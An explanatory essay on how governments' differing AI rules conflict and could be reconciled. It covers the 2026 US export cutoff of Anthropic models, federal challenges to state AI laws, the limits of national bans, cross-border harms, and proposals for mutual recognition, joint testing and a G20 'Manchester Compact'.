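A government has much more control over a developer on its own territory than over one abroad. When the United States used export controls in June 2026 to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the cutoff took effect within about a day. It included people defending computer systems in partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Foreign users had no part in the decision and no obvious way to appeal.

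The restrictions ended within three weeks, but they gave other governments a reason to depend less on American AI. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* argues that distrust of US technology and the US government was already a leading reason for countries to want their own AI, and that the cutoff strengthened it. Foreign diplomats had already complained that the first preview of Mythos went only to US participants. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that decisions about access to frontier models are quietly moving out of open politics.

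Allies still wanted to cooperate, but on conditions. In late June, the EU had joined a US-led effort to secure AI supply chains, but an EU spokesperson said its legislation was "not up for negotiation", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted partners to help design similar controls rather than have them imposed.

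### Washington against the states

In the United States, federal law overrides conflicting state law, which lawyers call preemption. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. President Trump then tried to achieve something similar without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, required the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

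The order does not itself cancel any state law, as Baker Botts' *March 2026 federal deadlines that will reshape the AI regulatory landscape* explains. The task force must persuade judges that a law burdens interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal rules or is otherwise unlawful. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), the Justice Department set up the task force in January and was the only agency to meet the order's March deadline.

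A recent Supreme Court decision counts against the commerce argument. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs confined in very small spaces, although nearly all the pork sold there comes from other states. A state can therefore sometimes set conditions that change how companies operate elsewhere. But the justices disagreed about their reasons, so a challenge to an AI law could still succeed.

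The test case was a 2024 Colorado law that would have made companies manage the risk of discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as those about jobs or loans. xAI sued in April 2026. According to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, the Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the law would in effect force companies to consider race, sex and religion. On 14 May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one that relies mainly on notices to the people affected.

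The lawsuit may have led Colorado to act sooner, but industry had opposed the law from the start and the state had already delayed it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules could override a law like Colorado's. By then Colorado had repealed the law named in the proposal (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

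Other states have continued to pass AI laws. Levy (2026) found in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that they were turning to more targeted bills after governors vetoed or otherwise blocked broader ones. Supporters of a single federal standard say companies can't reasonably follow 50 sets of rules. But 36 attorneys general from both parties opposed a federal ban on state AI laws, according to NAAG's *Bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general opposes federal ban*. With no federal standard to replace them, overriding the state laws would leave many AI risks without any specific rule.

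Congress is now arguing about how much state law a federal AI law should override. The draft of June 2026 would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026)). The narrower FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which are also the main subjects of the new state laws on frontier models.

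In November one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed making the federal rules a floor, so that more protective state laws would survive (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). If federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. A state law with a shorter deadline that covered fewer incidents would be harder to judge, and it is unclear who would decide which law was more protective. At the end of November, the federal effort had produced no statute or court ruling that overrode a state AI law.

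### Why strict bars leak, and how they spread

A country can order internet providers to block a website, but residents can get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. Most people won't bother, so a block can still help keep a chatbot out of schools or make a company change its product, but it is much less useful for stopping a few determined hackers.

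Open weights weaken a ban further because the user no longer needs the developer's website. When Britain's AI Security Institute compared open and closed models on hacking tasks, the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A country that blocks a closed model because of its hacking ability may therefore gain only about half a year before a similar model is available to download.

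The US review framework does not restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The Trump administration has considered other measures against Chinese models, such as requiring US companies that host them to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches. Such a requirement could work on large cloud companies, but not on someone running a downloaded copy at home.

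Strict rules can also spread beyond the jurisdiction that makes them. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect" when the rules come from the EU. Suppose a developer would earn $100 million a year in a small country and $2 billion in the EU, and meeting a strict rule in either place would cost $300 million a year. The developer would leave the small country but comply in the EU.

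Whether a developer applies one jurisdiction's rule worldwide depends on how easily it can split its product. X promised to block some of Grok's image features only in places where they were illegal, which is easy because a filter can check a user's location. A rule about training is harder to confine to one market, since making a second frontier model for Europe would be extremely expensive. Publication rules spread most easily, because once California makes a developer publish its safety framework, people in Kenya can read it too.

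### Should countries have different bars?

Two countries can reasonably make different decisions from the same test results. Suppose bad advice from a medical chatbot would do 100 units of harm. In a country with few doctors, good advice might do 10 units of good, so the chatbot would be worth using if it failed less than about 9% of the time (10 / 110). Where people can easily see a doctor, good advice might do only 1 unit of good, and the limit would fall to about 1% (1 / 101). Countries also disagree about privacy, sexual images and political speech, so a single worldwide rule would have to ignore the views of many of their citizens.

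Different decisions also help countries learn from each other. The United States avoided most of the harm from thalidomide partly because doctors elsewhere discovered the danger while the American application was still under review, and China grounded the 737 MAX two days before the United States did. A government that relies entirely on another's decision loses this protection. But people in the more permissive country bear the risk first. This kind of learning also works only if the harm appears soon and stays mostly where the product is sold.

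Some AI harms cross borders. In the running example, with a benefit of 10 and a harm of 10,000, the world's break-even chance of failure is about 0.1%. Suppose the developer's home country gets half the benefit (5) but, with 4% of the world's people, bears only 4% of the harm (400). Its break-even chance is 5 / 405, or about 1.2%, roughly 12 times the world's. A government that faithfully served its voters could therefore approve a release that was bad for humanity.

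Other countries can't protect themselves from this kind of risk by banning the product. Australia could not have kept OpenAI's agent out of its Medicare portal by blocking ChatGPT, because the agent ran inside OpenAI. National standards make most sense for harms that fall mainly on a system's own users. For hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, weak standards in one country put everyone at risk, so the case for a common minimum is much stronger.

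### Ways to reduce the conflict

| Approach | What governments would agree to do | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition | Accept each other's test results | Common guidance on testing, with no duty to accept results |
| Joint testing | Test the same models together | Some joint exercises, but no guaranteed access |
| Shared minimum standards | Require at least the same safeguards | A British proposal for 2027 |
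| Treaty | Make a minimum legally binding | No binding bar for frontier models |

Mutual recognition already works in medicine. The United States and the EU rely on many of each other's inspections of drug factories, which avoids duplicate visits. Each can still refuse a drug, because accepting another country's evidence doesn't require accepting its view of how much risk is tolerable. A similar arrangement for AI would let a small country use the results of expensive tests done elsewhere and still set its own standard for release.

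Before that can happen, testers need comparable methods. A network of ten members finished its first guidance on good testing practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Its members include the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya, but not China. Several national institutes also use Inspect, a British testing tool. This makes their results easier to compare, but a flaw in Inspect could distort all their results at once.

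Joint testing lets institutes check each other's work directly. The British and American institutes jointly tested versions of Claude and OpenAI's o1 before their release in 2024. The Japanese and South Korean institutes are at an earlier stage. They held their first joint technical workshop, with 30 participants, on 8 and 9 October 2026, according to *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (春夏冬, 2026).

Suppose two institutes would each miss a dangerous ability 30% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would miss it only 9% of the time. The real improvement would be smaller because the institutes use similar methods. A second team could still catch mistakes, but only if it gets access to the model.

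In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that officials wanted to make sure US systems were secure first. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. The American concern was reasonable because early warning gives defenders time to fix flaws, but British hospitals and banks need that time too.

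Britain could do little about it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. Access returned after 17 days, when the Trump administration reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

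The reversal did not settle whether the secret US framework limits sharing with foreign governments. In August it was unclear whether any foreign governments could count as "trusted partners" with early access (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)). On 13 October, two days after the Telegraph's report, Conner still listed sharing with foreign governments among the open questions. Without a published rule, Britain can't be sure of keeping its access, and other countries don't know whether they could get the same access.

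Britain now wants countries to agree on minimum safeguards. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

1. AI does what people want, and they can notice when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Governments and the public hear about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly.
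3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
4. AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

These aims leave open how reliably a model must do what people want, which is the hardest part of setting a standard. The AI Security Institute plans to publish details of possible international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. It has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Governments could therefore agree on a standard and still be unable to tell whether a model met it.

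European, Japanese and South Korean standards bodies have also signed a letter of intent to study an alliance for common AI standards, modelled on 3GPP, which writes mobile phone standards (Telecompaper's *ETSI to explore 3GPP-inspired AI standards partnership with Japanese, South Korean peers*). Mobile phone companies had a strong commercial reason to agree because customers want phones that work on other networks, but an AI developer gains much less from a shared limit on its own releases.

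A treaty could give governments a reason to enforce such a limit. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law in general terms and sets no bar for releasing a frontier model. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a more practical example. It restricted trade in them with countries that hadn't joined, so joining became more attractive as membership grew. An AI treaty could similarly limit non-members' access to markets or advanced chips, though a hidden training run would be much harder to detect than a chemical plant.

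Market pressure would work poorly against the countries with the largest AI industries. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China to support its plan. American companies make the strongest closed models and Chinese companies make the best open ones, so if either country stayed out, its developers could still release models below the agreed minimum.
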